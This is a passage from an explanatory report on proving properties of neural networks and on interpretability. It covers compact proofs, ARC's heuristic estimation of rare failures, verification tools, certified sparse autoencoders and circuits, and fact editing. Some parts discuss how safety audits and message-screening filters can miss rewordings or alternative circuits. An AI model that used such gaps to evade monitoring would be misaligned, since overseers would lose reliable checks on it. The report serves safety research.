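The networks turned out to work in a simple way. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight, and raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output. In the list 5, 40, 12, 38, the number 40 gets about 3.4² ≈ 12 times as much weight as 38, or roughly 92% of the total, so the network answers 40. The last number in the list can also affect the output directly, but only slightly.

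Each piece of this explanation lets the verifier skip some work.

1. **Fewer kinds of list.** The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies, so a mixture of small numbers can't mislead the network more than the worst of them would alone. If the network is right on lists made only of 40, 38 and 5, and on lists made only of 40, 38 and 12, it is right on 5, 40, 12, 38. The verifier therefore needs to consider only the largest number, the last number and one other, which gives at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations. It assumes the worst order for each, which costs little because the order hardly matters to the network.
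2. **Small numbers together.** The head gives little weight to numbers well below the largest. The verifier can stop trying each of them in turn and assume that the head copies whichever would do the most damage.
3. **One pattern of attention.** The attention weights come from multiplying several matrices. If attention depends only on the size of a number, the product is close to one simple pattern, and in these networks that pattern was about 600 times as strong as the next. The verifier calculates the pattern and puts a worst-case limit on everything else.

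The table gives the averages for the 151 networks. "Cubic" means that the work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, here 64.

| Proof | What it relies on | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the network | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | Step 1 | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Steps 1 and 2 | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Low-rank attention | Steps 1 to 3 | 2²² | 67.5% |
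| Quadratic attention | The same, without multiplying the attention matrices together | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It still doesn't rule out errors on about 790,000 lists. Step 3 would save work only on networks larger than these.

Most of the lost accuracy comes from taking worst cases separately. Suppose two parts of a network help the right answer, and both depend on the same input number. When that number is low they contribute 10 and 0, and when it is high they contribute 0 and 10. The total is always 10, but a verifier that takes the minimum of each part separately gets 0 + 0 and can prove nothing. Someone who knows that the second part depends mostly on the shared number can have the verifier add that part's average for each value of the number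 to the first part before taking the minimum, which recovers the full 10. Without this trick, the sub-cubic proof guaranteed only 34.9% accuracy instead of 70.2%.

### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the sub-cubic one. To measure how much understanding each strategy used, they counted the free parameters it left unexplained. Brute force left about 2³⁰, the cubic proof 2¹⁴, and the shortest proofs 2¹² or 2¹³. So shorter proofs used more understanding but gave looser bounds.

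More understanding went with weaker guarantees, which seems like bad news for interpretability. But among proofs of the same type, the bound was tighter for networks that fitted the explanation better. Networks whose attention was closest to the single pattern in step 3 got the highest guarantees, although the fit explained at most about 40% of the variation. An explanation compresses what a network does, so a shorter one usually loses more information, though a more accurate one of the same length loses less.

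The guarantee weakened as the lists grew, but the proof saved far more computation compared with testing every list. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, the cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average, down from 95.3% for lists of four. Nobody could test all 10³⁶ possible lists, so this guarantee, unlike the one for the extracted adder, could not have come from trying every input.

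### Small errors that add up in the worst case

The part of attention that depends on a number's position does nothing useful. When Gross and colleagues deleted it, average accuracy stayed at about 99.9%. But the verifier still has to prove that it never does any harm. Proving this for components that seem to do nothing is the main obstacle to longer and more ambitious proofs.

The problem gets worse as small errors pass from one layer to the next. Suppose each neuron adds up 100 numbers from the previous layer, each off by about 0.001 and multiplied by 0.1 or −0.1.

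- If the errors are unrelated, most of them cancel. The sum is off by about 0.1 × √100 × 0.001 = 0.001, so the error doesn't grow.
- If the verifier can't show that they cancel, it must assume that they all push the same way. The limit it can prove is 0.1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.01, ten times larger.

After four such layers the typical error is still about 0.001, but the provable limit has reached 10. Something similar happened in the real networks when Gross and colleagues simplified each attention matrix separately. The provable error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the resulting bound useless. CompCert's 14 proofs could be combined without any such loss because each pass preserves a program's permitted behaviour exactly, whereas these simplifications are approximate.

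In these networks the verifier can simply multiply the matrices together and look at the result. In the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Filan (2025) asked Gross, the paper's lead author, why that wasn't good enough. Gross agreed that the multiplication is feasible even for large networks. But real language models have non-linear steps between the matrices, and a verifier would have to consider all the ways those steps might interact, which soon takes as much computation as running every input.

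Gross wanted to change the networks to suit the proof, much as seL4's developers changed their kernel. Extra training might suppress noise that does nothing. Noise that one circuit causes while doing something useful elsewhere is harder to deal with, since deleting it would damage the network. He suggested handling this second kind by arranging the network's internal directions systematically, so that a verifier can put an upper limit on their overlap without comparing every pair. In March 2025 he said he hadn't yet met a "fundamental total obstacle" to larger proofs.

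### Networks that combine rearrangements

Jason Gross also advised the best-known follow-up, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024). The paper studied networks that learn a group operation, a rule for combining two members of a set. Its main example was the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Doing two rearrangements one after the other is equivalent to doing a single rearrangement, which the network has to output.

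Two earlier teams had already explained such networks, and their explanations disagreed. Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed and turned their own explanation into a proof as follows:

1. The verifier builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates how far the idealised network's score for the right answer exceeds its score for any wrong one.
3. It works out a limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
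4. It counts an input as proved if the lead in step 2 is larger than the difference in step 3.

If the right answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network, and that lead can differ by at most 3 in the real network, the real network must be right. If the lead might differ by 6, the proof can't guarantee the real network's answer to that input, even if the answer is right. According to the explanation, the idealised network treats every pair of rearrangements alike, so the verifier can check it with one run instead of 14,400.

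The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.2 seconds for brute force. They guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 trained networks, but 0% for about half. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of those networks did depart from the explanation; some lacked part of the set of neurons it required. The failed proofs showed them that they understood only about half of their networks.

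Wu and colleagues also tried to base a proof on one of the earlier explanations, but it guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. The team that proposed the explanation had tested it by intervening on the network's internals and found no evidence against it. But Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same interventions on a network that the explanation could not fit. In this case, a proof was the more demanding test. However, a failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the verifier may have assumed worst cases that a better proof would avoid.

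According to the same paper, Yip and colleagues did related work in 2024 on networks that add numbers modulo a fixed number, as on a clock face. They found that the networks approximate an integral, and used this to quickly compute a bound on the networks' error. All these tasks have an exact mathematical specification, which the verifier needs to count correct answers.

### A measure of understanding or a dead end

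Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks and "morphed" into a way of measuring how well people understand them. A good explanation should yield a short proof with a tight bound, so researchers can score an explanation by the length of its proof and the tightness of the bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also describes compact proofs as a test for explanations that researchers have found by other methods.

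He thought the score would be especially useful if AI did the interpreting. A language model can label every neuron in a network with a plausible description, but people have little idea how far to trust the labels. A valid proof is much harder to fake. Checking AI interpretations is a good use for proofs even if nobody ever proves anything important about a large model. Researchers have since made similar attempts to certify replacement networks.

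Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, calls the 2024 paper "approximately a negative result" in *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, because similar proofs about real transformers would take too much computation. He says the computation grows slightly less than cubically with the network's internal dimension, but the paper's formulas are cubic or sub-cubic in the size of the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the cubic proof's three numbers would have at most 1.25 × 10¹⁴ combinations, which a data centre could handle. The more serious problem is that the formula applies only to a network with one attention layer and nothing else. Dougherty's conclusion still looks right for large models, since nobody has a proof method for them that is both tight and computationally feasible.

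AI's ability to write proofs quickly helps less here than it did with seL4, because Gross and colleagues already ignored the effort of finding a proof and counted only the work of checking it. If a bound is loose because of something nobody has explained, writing proofs faster won't tighten it. The AI would have to find a better explanation or retrain the network into a form that is easier to explain.

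### Giving up certainty

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical AI safety research, funded the 2024 paper and drew a different lesson from it. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (Hilton, 2024) called provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". A proof has to cover every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with why the network works. Proving that those interactions contain no hidden pattern is often extremely hard. For example, mathematicians can't prove that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though hardly anyone doubts it.

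ARC therefore wants what it calls heuristic explanations, which give a best guess on the assumption that there is no hidden structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For π, the guess is that a given digit appears one tenth of the time. If someone later finds a pattern in the digits, the guess changes, whereas a valid proof would still hold. ARC tried this on the networks that pick the largest number, using roughly the same analysis as the cubic proof but estimating the small errors instead of assuming the worst case. The estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did, though unlike a valid lower bound, an estimate can be too high.

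To judge such explanations, ARC uses surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. The total for an explanation has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains once you have it

Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It looks random, but its output is TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. Three explanations, each adding to the last, make this less surprising.

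| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three times in four on random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other, so one half is the exact opposite of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

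With no explanation, each TRUE counts as one bit, like a correct call of a coin toss, for a total of 256 bits. The last explanation takes 23 bits to state: 1 for the final OR, 15 for the pattern of NOT gates and 7 for the pairs of AND and OR gates. It leaves nothing to explain, because "A or not A" is always true. Here the best explanation is also a proof. For a circuit that scrambles its inputs like a cryptographic code, the best available explanation might be that its output looks random, and nobody could prove that.

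The two parts of the total correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound. But the two parts are in the same units, so we can use a single number to judge whether extra detail in an explanation is worth having.

### Estimating rare failures without samples

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center settled on the more specific goal of estimating a network's average behaviour better than random sampling can. Its *Competing with sampling* explains why this matters for safety. Suppose a detector flags an output as catastrophic only when three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, a catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in all.

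The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A proof would have to exclude that possibility, whereas a heuristic explanation can treat the conditions as independent until someone finds a reason not to. In this report's terms, ARC is trying to predict rare behaviour rather than rule it out.

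ARC also doesn't expect people to understand the explanations, which might be as large as the network and just as hard to read. An algorithm would use them to produce the estimate. This is very different from the usual aim of interpretability and closer to how verifiers treat machine-written proofs.

The clearest success so far is on networks with random parameters, before any training. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate how the activations are distributed at each layer and use the result to calculate the distribution at the next. For a single neuron this is easy. If its input z follows the standard normal distribution, and it outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, its average output can be calculated without sampling as 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40. For a whole network, the algorithm tracks the average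 activations, how pairs of neurons vary together and, when more accuracy is needed, how larger groups vary together.

In theory, for small enough errors, the method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. In tests on networks 256 neurons wide, its squared error was in some cases less than a hundredth of sampling's for the same amount of computing. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer, as safety work would need.

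Trained networks are harder because training adds structure, and the algorithm needs a description of that structure. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compared the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction and expected the step to trained networks to be much more difficult. A week later, in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) described methods for other random problems without learned parameters, such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas. In June, ARC announced a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

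*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal account from 2026, describes how the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to watch a network during training, record each new piece of structure as it appears, use the record to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and then train the network to reduce that estimate. Watching from the start matters because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's parameters ended up like that, studying them afterwards would be hopeless. The author acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem in which structure has to be found and used, and that it has spent very little time on real-world data, and writes that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

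ARC had conjectured that some estimator of this kind can always beat sampling by at least a modest, logarithmic factor. Its newest paper, *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026), gives estimators that do so for several problems, including random logical formulas. But the general conjecture is false, and an internal OpenAI model found the counterexample. ARC's weaker principle, that such an estimator can always at least match sampling, is still a conjecture. Part of it isn't yet formal, because ARC has no exact definition of the "mechanistic" reasoning that the estimator must use.

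## Certifying that an explanation matches the model

ARC gave up certainty so that it could handle larger networks. Other researchers still seek proof, but only that an explanation agrees with the model it explains.

Most explanations of language models come from a replacement network, a more readable network that researchers train to imitate part of the model. Suppose someone proves that a "deception" feature in the replacement network stays inactive on a set of prompts. The theorem applies to the model only if the two networks compute the same thing, or nearly so, for every prompt in the set. Cohn's finished proof about VIPER had a similar gap, since it linked two abstract models to each other but not to the chip.

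Testing can easily miss a mismatch. For example, the explanation "adds one to x" fits the 32-bit program y := x + 1 on every non-negative value except one. A proved limit on the mismatch is much more useful. If the replacement network's output is always at least 3, and the model's output never differs from it by more than 1, then the model's output is always at least 2. But if the proved limit is 50, we can conclude only that the model's output is at least −47.

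### Bounding every output of a network

Neural network verification tools can calculate such limits. A user supplies a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and the tool tries to prove that the network's output meets the condition for every input in the set. The set is usually a small box around one example, such as every image that can be made by changing each pixel of a given photograph by at most a small amount.

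A network with two neurons is enough to show how this works. Its input is x, and it computes

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, x − 1), y = a − b

The claim to prove is that y lies between 0 and 1 for every x from 0 to 2.

1. The tool first bounds each neuron separately. Neuron a lies between 0 and 2, and b lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This is true but too loose to prove the claim.
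2. The tool then splits the inputs at x = 1, where b switches on. For x from 0 to 1, b is 0, so y = x, which lies between 0 and 1.
3. For x from 1 to 2, both neurons are on, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

That proves the claim for infinitely many inputs. Step 1 failed because it took the worst case for each neuron separately, the same problem that weakened the compact proofs. Splitting into cases fixes this, but 300 neurons that can each be on or off could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. Practical tools therefore carry approximate formulas from layer to layer and split only where the bounds are too loose.

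The same method can compare a network with its explanation. Suppose someone explains the two-neuron network as "y = x". The tool treats the difference, x − y, as the output of one larger network and computes bounds on it. For x from 0 to 1, the difference is always 0, so the explanation is exact. For x from 0 to 2, the difference can be as large as 1. Whether the explanation is good enough depends on which inputs it needs to cover.

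### What the tools could prove in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reported results for 13 tools in the field's yearly competition, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One long-standing set of problems concerns small, 300-neuron networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first tried these problems, some took days and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per problem, proving 139 of the properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

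The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties it was given, each about small changes to the pixels of one image.

Transformers were much harder to verify. The competition's vision transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classified about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The winning tool proved 123 of 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the benchmark would not reliably expose a tool that "proves" false statements, because its designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples.

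The organisers counted at least one such mistake, either an incorrect result or a missing counterexample, for eight of the 13 tools. An unfinished tool had 955, the fourth-placed tool had 94, and the winner had one. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that others can check. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built a checker for such proofs and proved it correct in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*.

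Rounding is also a problem, as it was for compact proofs. Ladner and colleagues note that when an output is very close to the limit, the verdict can depend on the software that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes an attempt to verify the rounded arithmetic in the code itself, for networks of up to 170,000 parameters.

### How far features shift when a sentence is reworded

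*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applied these tools to two kinds of replacement network, sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A transcoder predicts the output of one of the model's processing steps from that step's input.

They define faithfulness with a single number, δ. In GPT-2, a small language model, the activations for one word at one layer are a list of 768 numbers. A sparse autoencoder is δ-equivalent to the model on a set of activations if, for every list in the set, each number it rebuilds is within δ of the original. For a transcoder, they compare its output with the output of the step it imitates. They count the replacement network as faithful if δ is "sufficiently small", but they don't set a threshold.

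To build the sets, they took sentences from Wikipedia and reworded them in three ways. The mildest replaced one word with a synonym, the next replaced all the main words before a chosen target word, and the strongest had a language model rephrase the sentence. They recorded the activations at the target word for each version and found the smallest box that contained them.

They first measured how much the list of the 20 most active features could change within each box. They calculated the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. For example, if two lists of 20 share 14 features, the overlap is 14/26 ≈ 0.54. The table gives averages over each model's layers.

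| Model | Replacement network | Overlap, one word replaced | Overlap, sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |
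| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.20 |

In the worst layer of GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, replacing one word reduced the overlap to 0.27, and rephrasing the sentence reduced it to 0.05, which means the two lists shared about two features out of 20. A safety auditor who relied on the list could form quite different impressions of two requests that mean the same thing.

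These figures probably overstate how much ordinary rewording changes the features, because Ladner and Althoff searched each box for the point where the features changed most, and that point may not correspond to any sentence. The worst case is still the right one to examine for a guarantee.

They also caution that the replacement network may not be the cause of the instability. GPT-2 itself changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of the one-word replacements, and a faithful imitation of an unstable model should be unstable too. Overlap also has to be read together with δ, because a replacement network that displayed the same harmless features for every input would get a perfect overlap score and be useless.

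### Certified limits on the mismatch

Ladner and Althoff couldn't calculate the exact worst-case δ, so they computed lower and upper bounds on it. A search for bad cases found a mismatch that definitely occurs, which set the lower bound, and a verifier computed an upper bound that no mismatch in the box can exceed. Each check took about a minute and a half on a laptop.

At layer 1 of GPT-2, the ceiling on the mismatch between the sparse autoencoder and the model was typically below 1. Rewording a sentence changed the model's own activations by similar amounts. The ceilings were higher at later layers, and the mismatches found by searching grew with them, so overestimation by the verifier can't explain the trend. Ladner and Althoff thought the later layers were arguably too unfaithful to interpret meaningfully.

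The method also worked on a much larger replacement network, a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features for Llama 3.2 1B. At layer 1, the typical worst-case δ was between 0.055 and 0.225 when one word was replaced, and between 0.19 and 1.9 when the sentence was rephrased.

They then retrained GPT-2's sparse autoencoder at layer 6. Their "verification-aware" training reduces the error on examples, as ordinary training does, but also penalises the size of the whole set of possible errors in each box. It reduced the certified ceiling by about 90%. The retrained network also used an average of 14 features at once instead of 74, which should make it easier to read, but it rebuilt ordinary sentences slightly less accurately.

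The 90% reduction started from a very high ceiling. After retraining, the typical ceiling was still about 50, while the box of rewordings for a typical sentence extended only about 0.7 either side of its centre. The proof therefore permits errors far larger than the changes that rewording causes. The gain also depended on the size of the box. When all 768 numbers could vary by 0.01 either way, the same training made the ceiling nearly three times as high.

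The effect on the features was also disappointing. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could exceed its lowest possible value. Even after retraining, only two or three of the original top 20 passed this test. The rest might also stay, but nobody has proved it. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the instability of GPT-2, which is reasonable, although the ceilings are loose enough to allow other explanations.

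Even a replacement network that rebuilds the activations accurately can lack a feature for a dangerous concept. An auditor reading its features will then never see that concept.

### From single layers to a whole model

All these certificates are for one layer at a time. Each takes a box of activations as given, without proving that the earlier layers keep the activations inside it. Ladner and Althoff would like to join the certificates as follows:

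1. Start with a box that contains every rewording of the input.
2. Prove that the first block of the model sends everything in that box into the box assumed for the second block.
3. Do the same for each later block, and prove at each one that the replacement network stays within δ.

Unlike in CompCert's chain of proofs, every stage here adds some slack, so each box must be larger than the last. At layer 6, the experiment's boxes were about five times too small for the chain to hold. Larger boxes are much harder to certify. When all 768 numbers could vary by 0.5 either way, even the retrained network's typical ceiling was about 18,000.

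*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to cover all 124 million parameters of GPT-2 at once and show that the model's next-word prediction stays the same when its input numbers change by up to 0.002. The method succeeded in 54% of the 50 cases, but tests showed that some of its certificates were wrong. A larger safety margin eliminated the errors the tests had found but reduced the success rate to 40%. Because testing determined the size of the margin, the result is a careful estimate and not a proof.

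### Circuits with provable guarantees

A circuit doesn't need a replacement network, because it is part of the original model. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by fixing the activations of everything outside it and checking whether the output stays roughly the same on some examples. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced the examples with proofs about continuous sets of inputs. They offer two guarantees:

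- **Input robustness.** With the rest of the network fixed at chosen values, the circuit's output stays within δ of the full network's output for every input in the set.
- **Patching robustness.** For each of a list of inputs, the circuit's output stays within δ even when the rest of the network takes any combination of values that some input in the set could produce.

To check these, they copy the circuit, join the copy to the full network and use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between the two outputs. In their experiments, circuits that researchers had found by sampling could stop matching the network after extremely small changes to the input. The new circuits came with a proof that this wouldn't happen within the set. But the experiments covered only vision models commonly used in verification research, not language models.

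Hadad and colleagues also asked what it means for a circuit to be as small as possible. In their toy example, a network has two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and six components. Its output is 1 if an odd number of the components are 1, and it always equals q. Component 1 computes q, components 2 and 3 each compute p, and component 4 is 1 if exactly one of p and q is 1.

The circuit made of components 1, 2 and 3 matches the network perfectly, and removing any one of them breaks the match. The circuit is still not minimal, because removing components 2 and 3 together leaves component 1, which matches the network by itself. Components 2 and 4 together also match the network perfectly, but neither does alone.

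So two circuits with no parts in common can both pass a perfect test of faithfulness. A proof that an explanation matches the model's output doesn't show that the explanation is the only one, or that disabling the circuit it describes would stop the behaviour. Someone who removed component 1 to change the network's answer would have to check what the remaining components did without it.

### Sound, complete and tractable

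Agarwal (2026) argued in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no procedure for certifying AI systems over unlimited inputs can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound procedure never certifies an unsafe system, a complete one never rejects a safe system, and a tractable one has a running time that doesn't grow explosively with the size of the system.

The first argument is that checking even simple properties of common neural networks is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, any sound and complete method will take impractically long on some networks. Rice's theorem sets a stronger limit for systems that can run any possible program, since it shows that no algorithm can always decide correctly whether such a system has a given nontrivial property. Agarwal acknowledges that only the NP-completeness result applies to deployed language models, because their memory and precision are limited.

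The second argument is that testing a finite number of inputs can't always show whether a system is aligned. For example, suppose a system receives a number x between 0 and 1, outputs 1 if x is greater than θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 isn't, but they give the same answer unless x falls between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that tries a finite number of inputs might miss that range, however fast its computer is. Whichever inputs it tries, some aligned system and some misaligned one will differ only on inputs it didn't try.

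This second argument is sound for testing but not for verification in general. Anyone who can read the system's parameters can look up θ and compare it with 0.05. Hoare proved a property of y := x + 1 for infinitely many integers without running the program. Agarwal counts only the inputs a verifier tries, and so leaves out the advantage that program verification and interpretability are both meant to get from examining a system's internals.

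The computational argument holds, but only for the hardest cases. It rules out a universal certifier that takes any model and always returns the right answer in reasonable time. Rice's theorem also applies to ordinary programs, yet people still verified seL4 and CompCert, because they only needed proofs for those particular programs and had designed them to be provable.

Giving up any one of the three properties leaves something achievable.

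- **Give up tractability.** Exact solvers can settle properties of small networks or components, though some cases may take far too long.
- **Give up completeness.** A fast tool can certify a limited set of inputs and answer "don't know" when its bounds are too loose.
- **Give up soundness.** Benchmarks and other tests are quick and apply to any system, but an unsafe system can pass them.

Agarwal tried the second option on a network with 32 hidden neurons that was meant to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square of inputs. A simple bounding method certified regions covering up to 49% of the square, but its bounds were too loose to certify regions covering 64% or more. This is weak evidence about the method's completeness, because the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so the property may have been false somewhere in the full square.

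### Exact claims about limited sets of inputs

Some interpretability researchers now aim for this kind of limited certificate. One proposal is to prove exact claims about bounded domains (precisely defined sets of inputs) rather than theorems of the form "this model will never produce harmful output". For example, someone might prove that one part of a network can't activate a forbidden feature on any input in the domain, or that an edit removes a fault in the domain without changing any other behaviour there. Similarly, software engineers can prove that particular routines in a web browser use memory safely, even though they can't prove that the browser will never crash.

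The proofs would start from regions where each neuron stays either on or off. Within such a region, many kinds of network do only linear arithmetic, as the two-neuron network did for x from 1 to 2. Researchers would then work out what the important directions in the activations mean and prove that a circuit matches a short program throughout the domain. If the circuit could be bypassed, the search for a proof should turn up an input that bypasses it.

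This is a sensible aim, and it is how verification succeeded with software. But choosing the domain is difficult. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words and word fragments), so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. A fixed sentence with one token left blank has only 50,257 versions, and a computer can run them all. Proofs are most useful between these extremes, for domains too large to test exhaustively but regular enough to reason about. "All requests for medical advice" isn't such a domain, because nobody can define it exactly. A box around some known rewordings is exact, but it includes points that match no sentence and leaves out rewordings that nobody thought of.

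The specification problem also applies to the forbidden feature. A proof that the feature stays inactive prevents harm only if the feature is labeled correctly and the model can't produce the same harm through other features. The toy network with two separate circuits for the same answer shows how the second condition could fail.

Standard attention is also hard for exact solvers, so the proposal may require developers to redesign transformers for verification. Making networks easier to verify can reduce their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier trained so that tools could prove its answers stable under small changes to the pixels. It classified 84% of ordinary images correctly, but the same design got 57% right when trained to withstand changes four times as large.

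Small components are the most practical targets for now. One of the competition's benchmarks uses networks that could screen messages to a chatbot, for instance to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons classifies them. Two tools settled all 1,080 properties tested on these networks, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662. A developer could retrain such a filter until the proofs succeeded. But the proofs begin with the 30 numbers, so they don't cover the language model that produces them. A new way of asking the same question might also produce numbers outside the ranges the proofs cover.

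## Editing and steering models through their internals

A programmer who finds the line that causes a bug usually knows where to fix it. If `y := x + 1` should have added 2, she changes the 1 to a 2. Many interpretability researchers expected that finding where a language model computes something would likewise show where to change it. This has turned out to be only partly true, and some of the most effective ways to change a model don't require looking inside it.

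People who intervene on a model's internals mostly use one of two methods. Knowledge editing permanently alters parameters that researchers think hold a fact. Steering leaves the parameters unchanged and adds a direction to the model's activations while the model runs.

### Rewriting a fact in the parameters

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, give the example of a model that completes "Lionel Messi plays for" with "FC Barcelona", which an editor wants to change to "Inter Miami". ROME, a well-known editing method from 2022, treats a matrix of parameters, W, as a memory. The matrix belongs to an MLP layer, one of the processing layers that sit between a model's attention layers. When the model reads Messi's name, W receives a list of numbers, k, that identifies him, and returns another list, v, that carries what the model associates with him:

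Wk = v

The editor searches for a value v* that would make the model answer "Inter Miami", and then adds a change Δ to the matrix so that

(W + Δ)k ≈ v*

Suppose k is (1, 0), v is (1, 0) and v* is (0, 1). The simplest Δ multiplies v* − v = (−1, 1) by the incoming key's overlap with k and adds the result to the output. Messi's key overlaps completely, so his value becomes (0, 1). A player with the key (0, 1) has no overlap and keeps his old value. But a player with the key (0.6, 0.8) has an overlap of 0.6, so his value shifts by (−0.6, 0.6), and the model may now place him in Miami too.

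ROME uses statistics about other subjects to limit this spillover. Even so, Barez and colleagues report that early editors such as ROME substantially damaged models' general abilities, and that newer ones, such as AlphaEdit and CrispEdit, have largely reduced this damage.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

ROME's designers chose which layer to edit with a method called causal tracing, which works as follows:

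1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001.
3. They run the noisy version again, but restore the original activations at one place in the model, usually a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact that place is supposed to carry.

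If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.462, their tracing effect would be (0.462 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5, or half of the probability lost to the noise.

Averaged over many facts, the effect was largest in the early-to-middle layers, so ROME edits there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this reasoning held for individual facts. The team traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already got right. Many seemed to be stored outside the layers that editing methods normally change. The team then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, trying the edit at nine of the model's 28 layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

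Edits worked no better at the layers where tracing found the fact, which suggests that location mattered little. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

Much of the variation behind those percentages probably came from failures at the last layer, since ROME scored above 96% on average at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested. That left tracing little to explain. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most on an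 artificial task designed to resemble it, in which the editor forces the model to give the right answer to a noisy input. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

Hase and colleagues suggested that many layers could store a fact but only some do, so editing a different layer can override the stored version. They concluded that where a fact is stored and how to edit it are different questions. Barez and colleagues still illustrate ROME with an engineer who traces a leaked password to one layer and edits that layer. On this evidence, tracing the password probably wouldn't improve the edit.

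### Later tests of location

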